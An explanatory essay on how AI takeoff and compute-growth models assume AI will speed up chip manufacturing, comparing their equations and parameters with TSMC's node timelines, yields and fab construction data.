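# How models of AI takeoff and compute growth assume AI will speed up chip manufacturing, and what the evidence shows

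## How chips are made and how AI could speed it up

Models of AI takeoff calculate how fast AI would improve once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Most of that work is software research, but some models also let AI improve the chips it runs on. These models include a hardware feedback loop, in which AI helps chip companies make better or more chips, those chips are used to train and run better AI, and the better AI helps the chip companies further. Part of this loop is desk work, such as circuit design. The rest happens in factories, where progress depends on machines, materials and long trial production as well as on ideas.

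### Fabs, wafers and the companies behind them

A chip starts as a small patch on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that measures 300 millimetres across in today's advanced chip factories, or fabs. Machines in the fab build circuits on the wafer layer by layer. They deposit a film of material, print a pattern on it with light, and etch away the parts the pattern leaves exposed. The pattern comes from a mask, a plate that works much like a stencil. An advanced chip has dozens of these patterned layers, called mask layers, and each must line up with the ones beneath it to within a few nanometres.

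A stray particle or a slight misalignment can ruin a chip. The share of chips on a finished wafer that work is called the yield. A new manufacturing process usually starts with a poor yield, and engineers then track down the causes of chip failures one by one. The rise in yield from the first wafers to mature volume production is called the yield ramp.

Public statistics on chipmaking mostly omit yield. The OECD's *The chip landscape* (2025), which covers 1,433 fabs worldwide, measures capacity in wafer starts per month, the maximum number of wafers a fab can process in a month. Two fabs with the same listed capacity can therefore produce very different numbers of usable chips.

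A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, consisting of a transistor design and the materials and steps used to make it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, calls its recent nodes N3, N2 and A14. The names suggest 3 nanometres, 2 nanometres and 14 angstroms (1.4 nanometres), but they are closer to brand names than to measurements, and the OECD treats the nanometre figure as only "a very rough proxy" for how advanced a fab is. A new node can change the transistor's basic design. N2, for example, is TSMC's first node with nanosheet transistors. Tom's Hardware explains that the gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel on all sides in these transistors, so less current leaks and the transistor can shrink further.

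Several kinds of company share the work. NVIDIA designs AI chips and owns no fabs. TSMC is a foundry, meaning it manufactures other companies' designs; according to its annual report, it made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. Among the toolmakers, the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography scanners that print the patterns, and the American company Lam Research makes machines for depositing and etching. No one of these companies has all the know-how for an advanced chip. This matters for any claim that AI will "automate chip research", because that research happens in at least three places, under different owners.

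### One process from the laboratory to the factory

TSMC's A14, due in volume in 2028, is a convenient process to follow because the company has described most of its stages.

Years before production, researchers compare transistor designs and materials and test whether the manufacturing steps work in sequence. Some of this work takes place in shared laboratories, such as the Belgian research centre imec. It runs a pilot line, a small fab for experiments, whose planned work covers nanosheet processes for A14 and its successor A10, and a different transistor structure for A7 and beyond. Toolmakers also take part, since a new process may need machines that no factory has yet. In March 2025 ASML and imec agreed to install ASML's whole product range at imec, including its newest scanner. TSMC plans to begin using that class of scanner only in 2030, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a report on the company's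 October 2026 earnings call.

The foundry then turns the research into a manufacturing process. During 2025, TSMC's engineers were setting up a baseline for A14, a fixed sequence of steps against which they can test changes, and had begun working to improve its yield, the share of chips that work. By July 2026, close to 90% of the memory blocks on a test chip worked. That is a good sign, but the blocks hold only 256 megabits and are much smaller than a large AI chip. Larger chips are more likely to contain defects, so the same process would have a lower yield on them. Risk production, the early runs before a process is fully proven, should start in 2027.

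On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop a technology such as A14, build the capacity and ramp it up. Three months earlier, on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he had said that building a fab takes two to three years and ramping it up takes another one to two. Development and construction can overlap, so subtracting these figures from the total doesn't show how long the research takes. Wei was also answering questions about new competitors, which gave him some reason to stress the difficulty. Still, the dates of TSMC's own nodes are consistent with a slow process.

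N2 is further along than A14. It moved from setting the baseline to raising yield during 2025 and entered volume production in the last quarter of that year. Two quarters later it brought in 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue. *台積財報速評》Q3優於財測！2奈米占比衝8% 毛利率下滑有原因* (蘇, 2026) reported that this share rose to 8% in the third quarter of 2026, while the cost of the early ramp lowered the company's gross margin. The older N3 started volume production in late 2022, and TSMC expected N3's gross margin to reach the company average only in the second half of 2026, nearly four years later.

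Research continues after volume production starts. TSMC keeps land in Taiwan for ramping its newest node because the fabs have to work closely with the research teams there. Central research groups develop new nodes, while engineers in the fabs keep improving the processes already running. If AI helps with manufacturing research, some of that help could come years before the first sale and some years after.

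### Design, process and volume

Hardware can add computing power in three ways. Designers can arrange a chip's circuits better. Process engineers can make smaller, faster or more efficient transistors, or lose fewer chips to defects. And the industry can process more wafers. A simple product shows how these fit together:

computing power added = wafers × chips per wafer × yield × operations per second per chip

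Suppose a fab processes 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 large chips, at a yield of 60%. It produces 360,000 good chips a month. If engineers raise the yield to 75%, the same building and machines produce 450,000, a gain of 25%. A new design that made each chip 25% faster would add as much computing power. So would processing 2,500 more wafers a month at the old yield, though that might require a new fab.

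The subject here is manufacturing, which covers process and volume. In practice, process is hard to separate from design, because a new generation of AI chips often brings both a new design and a new manufacturing process, or node. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, tries to isolate the node's contribution. It estimates how much faster typical AI workloads would run if a large 12-nanometre chip were made at 3 nanometres with the same architecture and chip size. The estimated speedup is at most about 2.9 times, compared with the eightfold gain that people conventionally expect from three generations of scaling.

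The model divides running time into parts that wait on arithmetic, on memory bandwidth (how fast data can move in and out of memory) and on other delays. For large language models, it assigns 64% to arithmetic, 26% to bandwidth and 10% to the rest. Arithmetic becomes about 14.5 times faster at 3 nanometres, but the model holds memory bandwidth fixed. The time spent waiting on memory therefore doesn't shrink, so even infinitely fast arithmetic would make the whole workload less than four times faster.

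Holding bandwidth fixed is a reasonable way to isolate the logic process, but it underestimates what manufacturing as a whole contributes, because fabs also produce faster memory. The article's cost figures may be more informative. A 3-nanometre wafer costs 2.62 times as much as a 12-nanometre one, but the cost per transistor is half as high. Almost all of that fall comes before the last step, from 5 to 3 nanometres, which lowers the cost per transistor only from 52% to 50% of the 12-nanometre level. On these figures, the newest nodes offer faster and more efficient transistors, but hardly any cheaper ones.

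### How the loop is supposed to work

Researchers measure compute, or computing work, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Price-performance (FLOP/$) is the number of operations a buyer gets per dollar spent on a chip, and it is the usual measure of hardware progress in takeoff models. For example, a $20,000 chip that performs 10^15 operations a second and runs continuously for a year delivers about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

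FLOP/$ is an imperfect measure of factory improvements because it depends on prices. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 蘇, so its customers paid about three dollars for every dollar of production cost. A chip designer such as NVIDIA then adds its own margin. A better yield increases the number of good chips and lowers the cost of each one even if prices stay the same, but FLOP/$ improves for the final buyer only if these companies pass on the saving.

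*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes the loop roughly as follows. AI takes over research work at companies like NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, which leads to chips that perform more operations per second. Developers use those chips to train more capable systems and to run more copies of existing ones, which is like hiring more researchers. This larger and more capable AI workforce then does further chip research.

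They call this the chip technology loop and distinguish it from a chip production loop, in which AI and robots build and operate more fabs. The first loop improves the quality of chips and the second increases their quantity, so NVIDIA's design work and TSMC's process work both belong to the first. Manufacturing, as defined above, includes the process research in the first loop and all of the second. They note that the distinction is not clean, since process improvements can let the same fabs produce more chips.

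The difference matters because the delays vary widely. According to Davidson and colleagues, a new chip design can go into production within weeks, although printing as many new chips as already exist would take around a year at recent growth rates. Fitting new technology into existing fabs takes months. Improvements to ASML's machines must wait until the new machines are built and installed, and a new fab takes years. "Months" is a fair estimate for adjusting a process that is already running, but TSMC's five to seven years is a better guide for a new node. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to shorten the delays as it improves.

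### What acceleration would look like

If AI speeds up chip manufacturing, it should change quantities that the industry can measure. Four of these quantities cover most of the inputs the models need, and TSMC's statements in 2026 give rough starting values for some of them.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Recent pace at TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| Time between nodes | Years from one node's volume production to the next | N3 in late 2022, N2 in late 2025, A14 planned for 2028 |
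| Yield ramp | Months from a process's first wafers to mature yield | One to two years to ramp up a new fab, which includes raising output as well as yield |
| Good chips per fab | Wafers per month × chips per wafer × yield | Rising wafer output, with no figure given |
| Fab construction | Years from the start of building to a finished fab | Two to three years |

Each of these can mislead on its own, so what matters is the gain per year. A company could shorten the time between nodes by making each step smaller. TSMC says A14 will run 10 to 15% faster than N2 at the same power, or use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed, and will fit close to 20% more circuitry into the same area. Releasing two nodes in three years, each with half that gain, would not speed up progress.

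Construction time has a similar problem, because a fab isn't ready to produce chips when its building is finished. TSMC had completed construction of its second Arizona fab by April 2026 and planned to begin volume production in the second half of 2027. By October it was installing equipment and had brought the date forward to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张. Even on the faster schedule, volume production would start more than a year after construction ended, and faster building work would not shorten that gap.

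Chipmakers can also increase output without building new fabs. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre chips, shifting capacity between nodes and getting more wafers out of its existing fabs. A model that correctly assumes the number of fabs is fixed over a year or two could therefore still underestimate how many chips will be made.

The hardest part is deciding what caused an improvement. TSMC invested $101 billion over the three years to 2025, and as of July 2026 it planned to spend $60 to 64 billion in 2026 alone. It is pressing builders and toolmakers to deliver early because demand for AI chips exceeds what it can supply. Spending and pressure on suppliers can open a fab some months earlier even if AI plays no part in the engineering. Before crediting AI with a faster ramp or a higher yield, one would want to compare the production line with similar lines that did not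 use AI, or at least with the same line before it adopted AI.

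## Where manufacturing sits in the main models

Takeoff models differ in whether AI can change the supply of chips. Economists call chip progress endogenous if the model calculates it partly from what AI can do, and exogenous if the modeller sets it beforehand. Chips may still improve every year in an exogenous model, but the pace is the same however capable AI becomes. Several of the models below treat one of chip quality and chip quantity as endogenous and the other as exogenous.

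### The Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model to estimate how long AI would take to get from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to automating all of them. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that published the work in 2023, gives a median of about three years. The simulation follows the effective compute in the largest training run, meaning its computing work adjusted for the quality of the software:

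effective compute = software × FLOP/$ × dollars spent on computing

Two factors in this product describe hardware. In the longer *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson treats worldwide spending as roughly the number of chips and FLOP/$ as the work each chip can do. He assumes that all gains in FLOP/$ come from research and all growth in spending comes from producing more chips. He sets aside the possibility that strong demand raises chip prices.

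Yield is hard to place in this scheme because research raises it, but higher yield produces more chips rather than faster ones. Davidson fitted his research equation to historical FLOP/$, which already includes past yield gains that customers received as lower prices. Adding those gains to the number of chips as well would count them twice.

On the research side, AI has a direct role. In its simplest form, the equation for hardware research is:

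I = K^α × L^((1−α)(1−f)) × C^((1−α)f)

Here, I is the research input in a year, K is physical equipment, L is the number of human researchers, and C is the effective compute running AI researchers. The share of cognitive tasks that AI has automated is f, and the share of research input that equipment supplies is α. Even at f = 1, when AI does all the cognitive work, research input still depends on equipment. The full model also limits how far extra cognitive work can make up for scarce equipment.

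The equation shows when AI would start to dominate the growth of research input. If AI does a quarter of the cognitive tasks and its effective compute grows at 100% a year, then with Davidson's α of 0.3 it adds 0.7 × 0.25 × 100%, or 17.5 percentage points, to that growth. This is about the same as the 17% growth Davidson expects from human investment after "wake up", the moment when companies and governments recognise what AI is worth. He places wake up at the point where AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. From then on, a rapidly growing share of the world's effective compute goes to software and hardware research.

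AI does not speed up chip production in this way. Davidson sets in advance how fast spending on chips rises as a share of the world economy, with total spending doubling about every three years. AI can add to this only by making the whole economy grow faster. If AI raised world growth from 3% to 7%, spending on the largest training run would grow 4 percentage points faster. An AI system that was exceptionally good at installing tools or scheduling a fab would have no special effect on the number of chips. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that AI starts to matter for hardware research, relative to rising human investment, when it has automated about 25% of cognitive tasks, and for spending on chips when it has automated about 45%.

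Linking chip output to the whole economy could underestimate or overestimate its growth. Davidson thinks AI could plausibly boost chip output a good deal even if it barely affected some other sectors, since chips would be in such high demand. But the link also lets general growth turn into chips rather easily, because a booming economy makes more money available for fabs without making lithography scanners any quicker to build.

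The model has no variable for fabs. Davidson used fab construction times as one piece of evidence for how fast chip production might grow, and he included an optional delay between inventing a better chip and starting to manufacture it. The simulation also separates the chips made in a year from the stock already in use, so a better design takes time to change the total. Davidson therefore expects hardware research to have a less sudden effect than software research. On his best-guess numbers, AI-driven hardware research would "comfortably" sustain faster and faster doublings of FLOP/$, but at first fabs couldn't print the new designs fast enough to keep up.

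### Forethought's two chip loops

Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought in 2025, give AI a larger role in production. Their chip technology loop covers all the cognitive work in chip research, so it includes work that helps raise yields, such as reading defect data and choosing the next experiment. Their chip production loop, which needs robots, covers the physical work of running production lines, building fabs and mining raw materials.

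Davidson and colleagues estimate how likely each of the two loops is to keep accelerating once AI has fully automated it, rather than simulating the loops. A loop keeps accelerating if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, because each doubling then arrives sooner than the one before.

| Loop | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|
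| Software | About 50% | About 13 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | About 65% | About 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | About 80% | About 5 orders of magnitude |

Better chip technology could multiply effective compute by about a million, and greater production could multiply it by another hundred thousand. Capturing all the sun's energy from space would increase production by a further factor of a billion. The odds also rise to about 75% when the software and chip technology loops run together, and to about 90% when all three do. All these probabilities leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

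The 65% is based mainly on the historical record, in which each doubling of all hardware research inputs produced roughly five doublings of FLOP/$. Davidson and colleagues expect a lower return in future because AI would supply only the cognitive part of those inputs and because chips are approaching physical limits. They still think the return is more likely than not to stay above one.

The argument for chip production instead assumes that robots can build every kind of machine and building. Twice as many robots could then build twice as many machines and buildings, and any improvement in the robots would push the return above one. This argument ignores resource scarcity, though Davidson and colleagues note that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. It also requires robots that can do every physical job in the supply chain, so the 80% is a judgement about a fully automated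 industrial economy and provides little evidence of how much AI could help a fab that people still run.

Acceleration can also be slow. If the first doubling of chip output took three years and each later doubling took 20% less time than the one before, output would grow 32-fold in about ten years. That would easily pass Forethought's test, but a model of a two-year takeoff could leave out nearly all of it.

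### The 2026 innovation network

Separate odds for each loop don't show how weak loops in different areas might combine. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an innovation network, a model in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. For example, better chips can run more AI software researchers, and better software gets more chip research out of each chip. This technological feedback operates alongside economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research.

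Working against both are diminishing returns: as a field advances, each further improvement takes more effort. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, when the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome them. A version with only two sectors shows how this works. Take software and hardware, hold human labour and spending on chips constant, and leave out physical equipment. With research equations like Davidson's from 2023, growth is explosive if:

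f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H > 1

The subscripts S and H stand for software and hardware. Each f is the share of that sector's research tasks that AI has automated, from 0 to 1. Each r is the return on research, the number of times the sector's technology doubles when its cumulative research input doubles. If both sectors had the same f, doubling cumulative research input in both would double effective compute r_S + r_H times and yearly research input f × (r_S + r_H) times. If that second number is above 1, yearly research input grows faster than the cumulative total, and progress speeds up. The general model has more channels than this small one, and its economic feedback makes explosive growth easier to reach.

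Automating even a small share of hardware research can turn slowing progress into explosive growth. If AI does all software research with a return of 0.8, the sum is 0.8 and progress slows over time. If AI also does 5% of hardware research with a return of 5, that adds 0.25, so the sum becomes 1.05 and growth is explosive. With a hardware return of 2.5, the sum would be 0.925 and progress would still slow. The outcome depends heavily on the hardware return, which nobody can observe directly for future chips.

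In their main result, from a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years, meaning a date at which the modelled quantities become infinite. Real growth would run into physical limits first, so the date is best read as a sign of very rapid growth. They also find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

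It is harder to tell how much of this depends on chips. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Davidson and Houlden that puts the return on cognitive software research at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, fully automated software research passes the threshold without help from hardware, which only changes the pace. If the return is 0.8 instead, hardware determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

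Manufacturing delays matter most in that second case. If every new chip design needs a fixed time before AI can run on it, the hardware available during each delay depends only on earlier research, and software alone is too weak to cause a takeoff. Growth can still accelerate over successive generations of chips, but the two-sector model no longer reaches a singularity at any finite date. Six years is also about as long as TSMC needs to develop a new node, build the capacity and ramp it up. For most of such a forecast, AI's help with hardware would have to come from new designs on existing nodes, higher yields and nodes already in development at the start.

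### GATE

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI, simulates the world economy as AI automates more work. An imaginary planner tries to make people as well off as possible over time by deciding each year how much to consume and how much to invest in chips, software research, hardware research and ordinary capital.

Hardware research responds to money and has no separate input for AI labour. Leaving out the time notation, the equation is:

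growth rate of H = θ × I^λ × H^(−φ) × Λ

H is hardware efficiency, in operations per year per dollar of hardware. I is yearly spending on hardware research, and θ is a constant chosen so that the equation fits recent progress. The exponent λ sets how much extra spending helps, while φ makes progress harder as chips improve. Λ starts at 1 and falls to 0 as efficiency approaches a ceiling, by default 100,000 times its level at the start of 2025.

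The default λ is only 0.14, so doubling research spending raises the growth rate by about 10%, for example from 27.5% a year to 30%. Ten times the spending would raise it to about 38%. Epoch AI bases φ on Davidson's estimate of hardware returns but reduces λ further, because research effort grows less than proportionally with spending. AI speeds up hardware research in GATE by making the world richer, which lets the planner spend more on it. If AI made chip engineers ten times as productive at the same cost, the equation would not reflect this unless the user adjusted its parameters. Epoch AI argues that total spending becomes a more suitable input as AI replaces people in research, and that users who expect human bottlenecks can choose a lower λ.

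Chip supply is where GATE comes closest to fabs. The planner cannot turn money into computing power at a constant price, because fast expansion strains the supply chain. With x as the computing power added in a year, as a share of the existing stock, the price rises above its frictionless level by this factor:

((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) / (χ·a·x)

The parameter a, two years by default, comes from historical fab construction times. The exponent χ, 4 by default, sets how steeply costs rise with faster expansion. With these defaults, adding 25% to the stock in a year costs about twice the frictionless price, adding 50% costs 3.75 times that price, and doubling the stock costs ten times that price.

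This is a reasonable way to represent scarce tools and slow construction, but it applies to all computing power, whatever its source. If designers doubled the speed of each chip and fabs made the same number of chips as before, the computing power added would double, and *GATE* would assign it a much higher cost, as if the industry had to build new fabs. But a better design on an existing node doesn't require that construction, so the model probably exaggerates the cost of design improvements, even if its costs are about right for new factories.

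AI also cannot lower these costs within a simulation. Users can change the parameters by hand to represent a breakthrough in fabrication, but more capable AI never causes one. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticised this in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. He found it unclear whether AI could substantially change how fast fabs are built in the model, and thought its assumptions amounted to ignoring superhuman performance. He had spent about three hours on the paper and skimmed parts of it, but the equations support him on this point. He also thought that GATE did better than earlier models at showing how income from AI could pay for more fabs.

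Hardware improvements also take effect more slowly than software improvements in *GATE*. Better software raises the output of every chip in use, but a better manufacturing process helps only the chips made with it. The model retires about 30% of the chip stock a year, so older chips take several years to replace.

### The AI 2027 forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 with a forecast of the world's AI computing power. The forecast extrapolates both chip improvements and growth in chip production from industry trends. In the scenario, AI researchers become much faster but do not speed up the fabs. The group's December 2025 model also takes growing computing power as an input. It lets AI automate coding and AI research, but does not include automated hardware research or chip production. Neither the scenario nor the later model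 has a hardware feedback loop, although AI companies get more computing power every year in both.

### Why some models hold hardware fixed

A software-only model estimates how far AI could improve with the chips that already exist. This partly serves to isolate the software feedback loop, but there are also good reasons to expect that loop to start first. AI companies own the data on their own software work and can test many changes automatically. Chip research is more varied, its experiments are physical, and much of the knowledge is held at other companies, where experienced engineers pass it on to apprentices. Davidson and colleagues conclude that AI will probably automate software first, then chip technology, and finally chip production.

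A stronger reason to focus on software is that it could improve much faster than hardware. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a rough calculation in which 100 million AI researchers double the efficiency of AI software in about a month. At that rate, software would improve 64-fold in six months. If FLOP/$ kept doubling every three years, new chips would provide only about 12% more FLOP/$ after six months, and only a fraction of the chips in use would be new. Davidson warns against trusting the exact numbers, and the calculation leaves out the computing power that software experiments need. But the gap is so wide that hardware progress over a few months would still be comparatively small even if the calculation were far off.

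Assuming a fixed stock of chips is harder to defend over a year or more. NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every twelve months when Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025, so a model that froze the stock for a year could miss roughly a doubling from ordinary growth in supply, even without AI-driven chip research. A modeller can account for this growth with an exogenous trend, as the AI Futures Project does, and still leave out the feedback loop in which AI speeds up chip production.

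The omission becomes serious if software progress slows down by itself. Software researchers need computing power to run experiments, and in the Full Takeoff Model a shortage of it can hold back software research no matter how many AI researchers there are. New chips would ease that shortage and allow new software designed for them. Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that software progress alone can't sustain acceleration, but only about a 25% chance that software and chip technology together can't. A software-only model leaves out the cases where acceleration continues only because chip technology also improves. The reasons for expecting AI to automate software research before hardware explain why the hardware feedback loop would start late, but they don't show that it would be weak.

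Holding hardware fixed is a sensible approximation for an intelligence explosion that takes months. For a takeoff of one to three years, a chip supply trend set outside the model probably captures most of what matters, unless AI can raise yields or output in existing fabs unusually quickly. Longer forecasts need to account for how AI changes manufacturing. None of these models treats wafers, yields and tools as separate limits on a fab's output.

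| Model | What AI can speed up | What limits it | Do fabs appear explicitly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | Hardware research directly; chip production only through growth of the whole economy | Equipment for research, diminishing returns, time to replace the chip stock | No, only an optional delay before manufacturing |
| Forethought's loops (2025) | Cognitive chip research, including process improvement; chip production once robots can do the work | Diminishing returns, physical limits, time to refit or build fabs | Yes, in the description, but without a simulation |
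| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) | Research in linked sectors, directly and through higher output | Diminishing returns and tasks that AI has not automated | No, in the condition for explosive growth |
| *GATE* (2025) | Hardware research and chip purchases, both through greater wealth | Weak returns to extra spending, a ceiling on efficiency, steep costs of fast expansion | No, construction times only inform the cost of expansion |
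| AI Futures Project forecasts (2025) | Software research only | Computing power, which follows an outside trend | No, only through the supply forecast |
| Software-only models | Software research only | A fixed stock of chips | No |

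## The assumed return on hardware research

Any model in which AI does hardware research needs a figure for how much chips improve when more research goes into them. Forethought and *GATE* both start from the one Tom Davidson estimated in 2023 for the Full Takeoff Model. It is the returns parameter, r: the number of times price-performance doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input means all the research effort spent so far. As Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain, 200 people working for a year supply twice as much of it as 100 people do. In terms of growth rates, the rule is:

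growth in FLOP/$ = r × growth in cumulative research input

If r is 5 and the world's accumulated chip research grows by 6% in a year, FLOP/$ grows by about 30%.

Even when r is high, each doubling of FLOP/$ takes more research than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/r). It takes 14% more when r is 5.2, twice as much when r is 1, and four times as much when r is 0.5. Takeoff models treat r = 1 as a threshold because, if doubling FLOP/$ doubles the number of AI researchers, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work only when r is above 1.

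### How Davidson estimated r

The *Takeoff speeds report* gives four estimates. In each, Davidson divides the growth of FLOP/$ over some period by the growth of cumulative research input.

| Period | Yearly growth in FLOP/$ | Yearly growth in cumulative input | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

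Davidson uses the last row, which covers graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that trains most AI systems. Dividing 28% by 5.4% gives 5.2. Both rates are continuously compounded, so 28% a year means that FLOP/$ doubled about every two and a half years.

Research input here means inflation-adjusted spending on semiconductor research and development. Davidson took the spending figures from the data behind *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), choosing a category that includes equipment, and extended them past 2015 at their recent growth rate. He read FLOP/$ values for 1970, 2008 and 2018 from Bio Anchors, an earlier report on AI timelines, and used Epoch AI's data for GPUs. The first three rows therefore depend on only three FLOP/$ values. The GPU row has the same input growth as the row above it, although the GPU row covers a longer period.

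Bloom and colleagues are better known for finding that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This large fall in research productivity still fits quite well with an r of about 5. If density doubled every two years for four decades, it doubled 20 times, which is about a million-fold increase. An 18-fold rise in effort over 20 doublings is about 16% more effort per doubling, which corresponds to an r of 4.8.

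A harder problem is whose research to count. Davidson's series covers the semiconductor industry, which spent about $80 billion on research in 2022. He notes that one could instead count only research on AI chips, or all research on computing and electronics, which is perhaps $400 billion. The choice matters because spending has grown at very different rates. NVIDIA's research spending grew by 14% a year from 2005 to 2021 and ASML's by 17% a year from 2016 to 2021, while TSMC's was growing by only 4 to 5%. If research behind better GPUs grew at NVIDIA's 14%, r would be 28% ÷ 14%, or 2. That is probably too low, since GPUs also benefited from the work of TSMC and others whose spending grew more slowly. Still, it is less than half of the 5.2 derived from the same record of GPU progress.

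The choice between a narrow and a broad definition of research input hardly matters for extrapolating the ordinary trend. The narrow definition has faster-growing input and a lower r, so both reproduce the same 28%. They give different answers once AI adds a large amount of research on top of the trend, because doubling cumulative input multiplies FLOP/$ by about 37 if r is 5.2, but only by 4 if r is 2.

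### Forethought's adjustments

Forethought's estimate of a 65% chance that the chip technology loop sustains acceleration depends on a return on hardware research of about 4. Davidson and colleagues derive that value in only a few lines.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Davidson's estimate, rounded, for all research inputs | 5 |
| Count only cognitive labour, at 60% of inputs | 3 |
| Add the gain from training more capable AI on the extra compute | 6 |
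| Allow for r falling as the easier improvements run out | 4 |

The return must be cut from 5 to 3 because AI adds only cognitive labour, not equipment. In an equation like the Full Takeoff Model's, where cognitive labour has a 60% share, doubling that labour while equipment stays the same multiplies research input by 2^0.6. Each doubling of cognitive labour therefore produces 0.6 × 5, or 3, doublings of FLOP/$. Davidson's 2023 value for the equipment share, 30%, would give 3.5 instead.

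Either way, the calculation assumes that the 60% or 70% holds however much cognitive labour AI supplies. That is reasonable for the first doubling. After ten doublings, there would be a thousand times as much cognitive labour for each experimental wafer, and one more doubling would probably help much less, by an amount that depends on the substitution parameter. The 60% also describes hardware research as a whole, but a team designing circuits needs far less equipment than a team developing a new process.

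Raising r from 3 to 6 changes what it measures from doublings of FLOP/$ to doublings of the research that AI can do. Better chips let a company run more copies of an AI system and train a more capable one. Davidson and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that doubling the size of a training run doubles the output from each unit of compute used to run the AI between one and two times. They use the lower figure, so doubling hardware doubles research output twice, once through more copies and once through better training. The higher figure would raise r to 9.

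This adjustment is fair when the question is whether the whole loop accelerates, but it doesn't measure how fast chips improve, so a forecast of FLOP/$ should leave it out. A simulation that already calculates AI's abilities from the size of its training runs, as the Full Takeoff Model does, should also leave it out, because including it would count the same benefit twice. The gain also comes later than the gain from running more copies, since a company must first obtain the new chips and complete a larger training run on them.

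Davidson and colleagues give a reason for the last cut, from 6 to 4, but no calculation. Even a constant r makes each doubling harder than the one before, but they claim that r itself declines, so the difficulty rises faster and faster. Davidson's table offers some support, since r fell about 40%, from 7.1 before 2008 to 4.3 in the following decade. The cut from 6 to 4 is one third, the same drop Davidson guessed in 2023 for software by the time AI can do all cognitive work. Davidson and colleagues then lower the figure again, by an unstated amount, because experts think the current way of making chips is approaching fundamental limits. They still consider r "comfortably above 1".

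Together, the adjustments multiply the starting value by 0.6 × 2 × 2/3, or 0.8, so they mostly cancel out. A starting value of 5 becomes 4, which is well above the threshold. The starting value of 2 estimated from NVIDIA's spending becomes 1.6, so a much smaller reduction from equipment bottlenecks or physical limits would bring it below the threshold.

### Putting r into the 2026 innovation network

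Forethought combines its feedback loops by adding their r values. With 1.2 for software and 4 for chip technology, the total is 5.2, far above 1. The two-sector version of the later innovation network by Davidson and colleagues weights each sector's return by the share of its research that is automated, so automating 5% of hardware research adds only 5% of the hardware return.

Whether growth is explosive can then depend on which step of Forethought's chain supplies the return on hardware research. Davidson's 5.2 contributes 0.26 to the sum, Forethought's final 4 contributes 0.20, and the value of 3, which allows for equipment but leaves out the gain in AI capability, contributes 0.15. Growth is explosive only if the sum exceeds 1. If AI did all software research with a return of 0.8, the sums would be 1.06, 1.00 and 0.95, so three defensible readings of the same historical data fall above,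 on and below the threshold.

### How much of r comes from the factory

All these values describe FLOP/$, which manufacturing can improve by making transistors smaller or faster, or by raising yield. FLOP/$ also rises without any change in the manufacturing process when designers devote more of a chip to arithmetic, when they let it calculate with shorter numbers, which need less circuitry per operation, or when the seller accepts a lower profit margin.

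*Defying Moore* estimates the gains from moving a large chip from 12 to 3 nanometres, which allow a rough calculation of the process's share. If yields are the same, dividing each gain by 2.62, the factor by which wafer cost rises, gives the gain per dollar.

| What is measured | Gain for a chip of the same size | Gain per dollar of wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | 14.5× | 5.5× |
| Number of transistors | 5.2× | 2.0× |
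| Speed on AI workloads, with memory bandwidth fixed | up to 2.9× | up to 1.1× |

Takeoff models usually measure hardware by how much arithmetic it can do, and by that measure the manufacturing process contributed a great deal. At 28% a year, GPUs would need about six years to improve 5.5-fold. So process research may well have supplied a large part of the gain in FLOP/$ during the period that Davidson's figure of 5.2 comes from. The 4.8 implied by Bloom and colleagues' finding is consistent with this, since density depends mainly on the manufacturing process. The gain in useful work was much smaller, though 1.1 is too pessimistic because memory also improved.

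Newer nodes offer much less. N3 and N2 entered volume production three years apart, and in that time a process would have to deliver 2.3 times as much arithmetic per wafer dollar to keep up with the GPU trend by itself. For the next step, from N2 to A14, which also takes about three years, TSMC states gains of close to 20% more circuitry in the same area and 10 to 15% more speed at the same power. Multiplied together, these gains give 1.32 to 1.38 times as much arithmetic per wafer.

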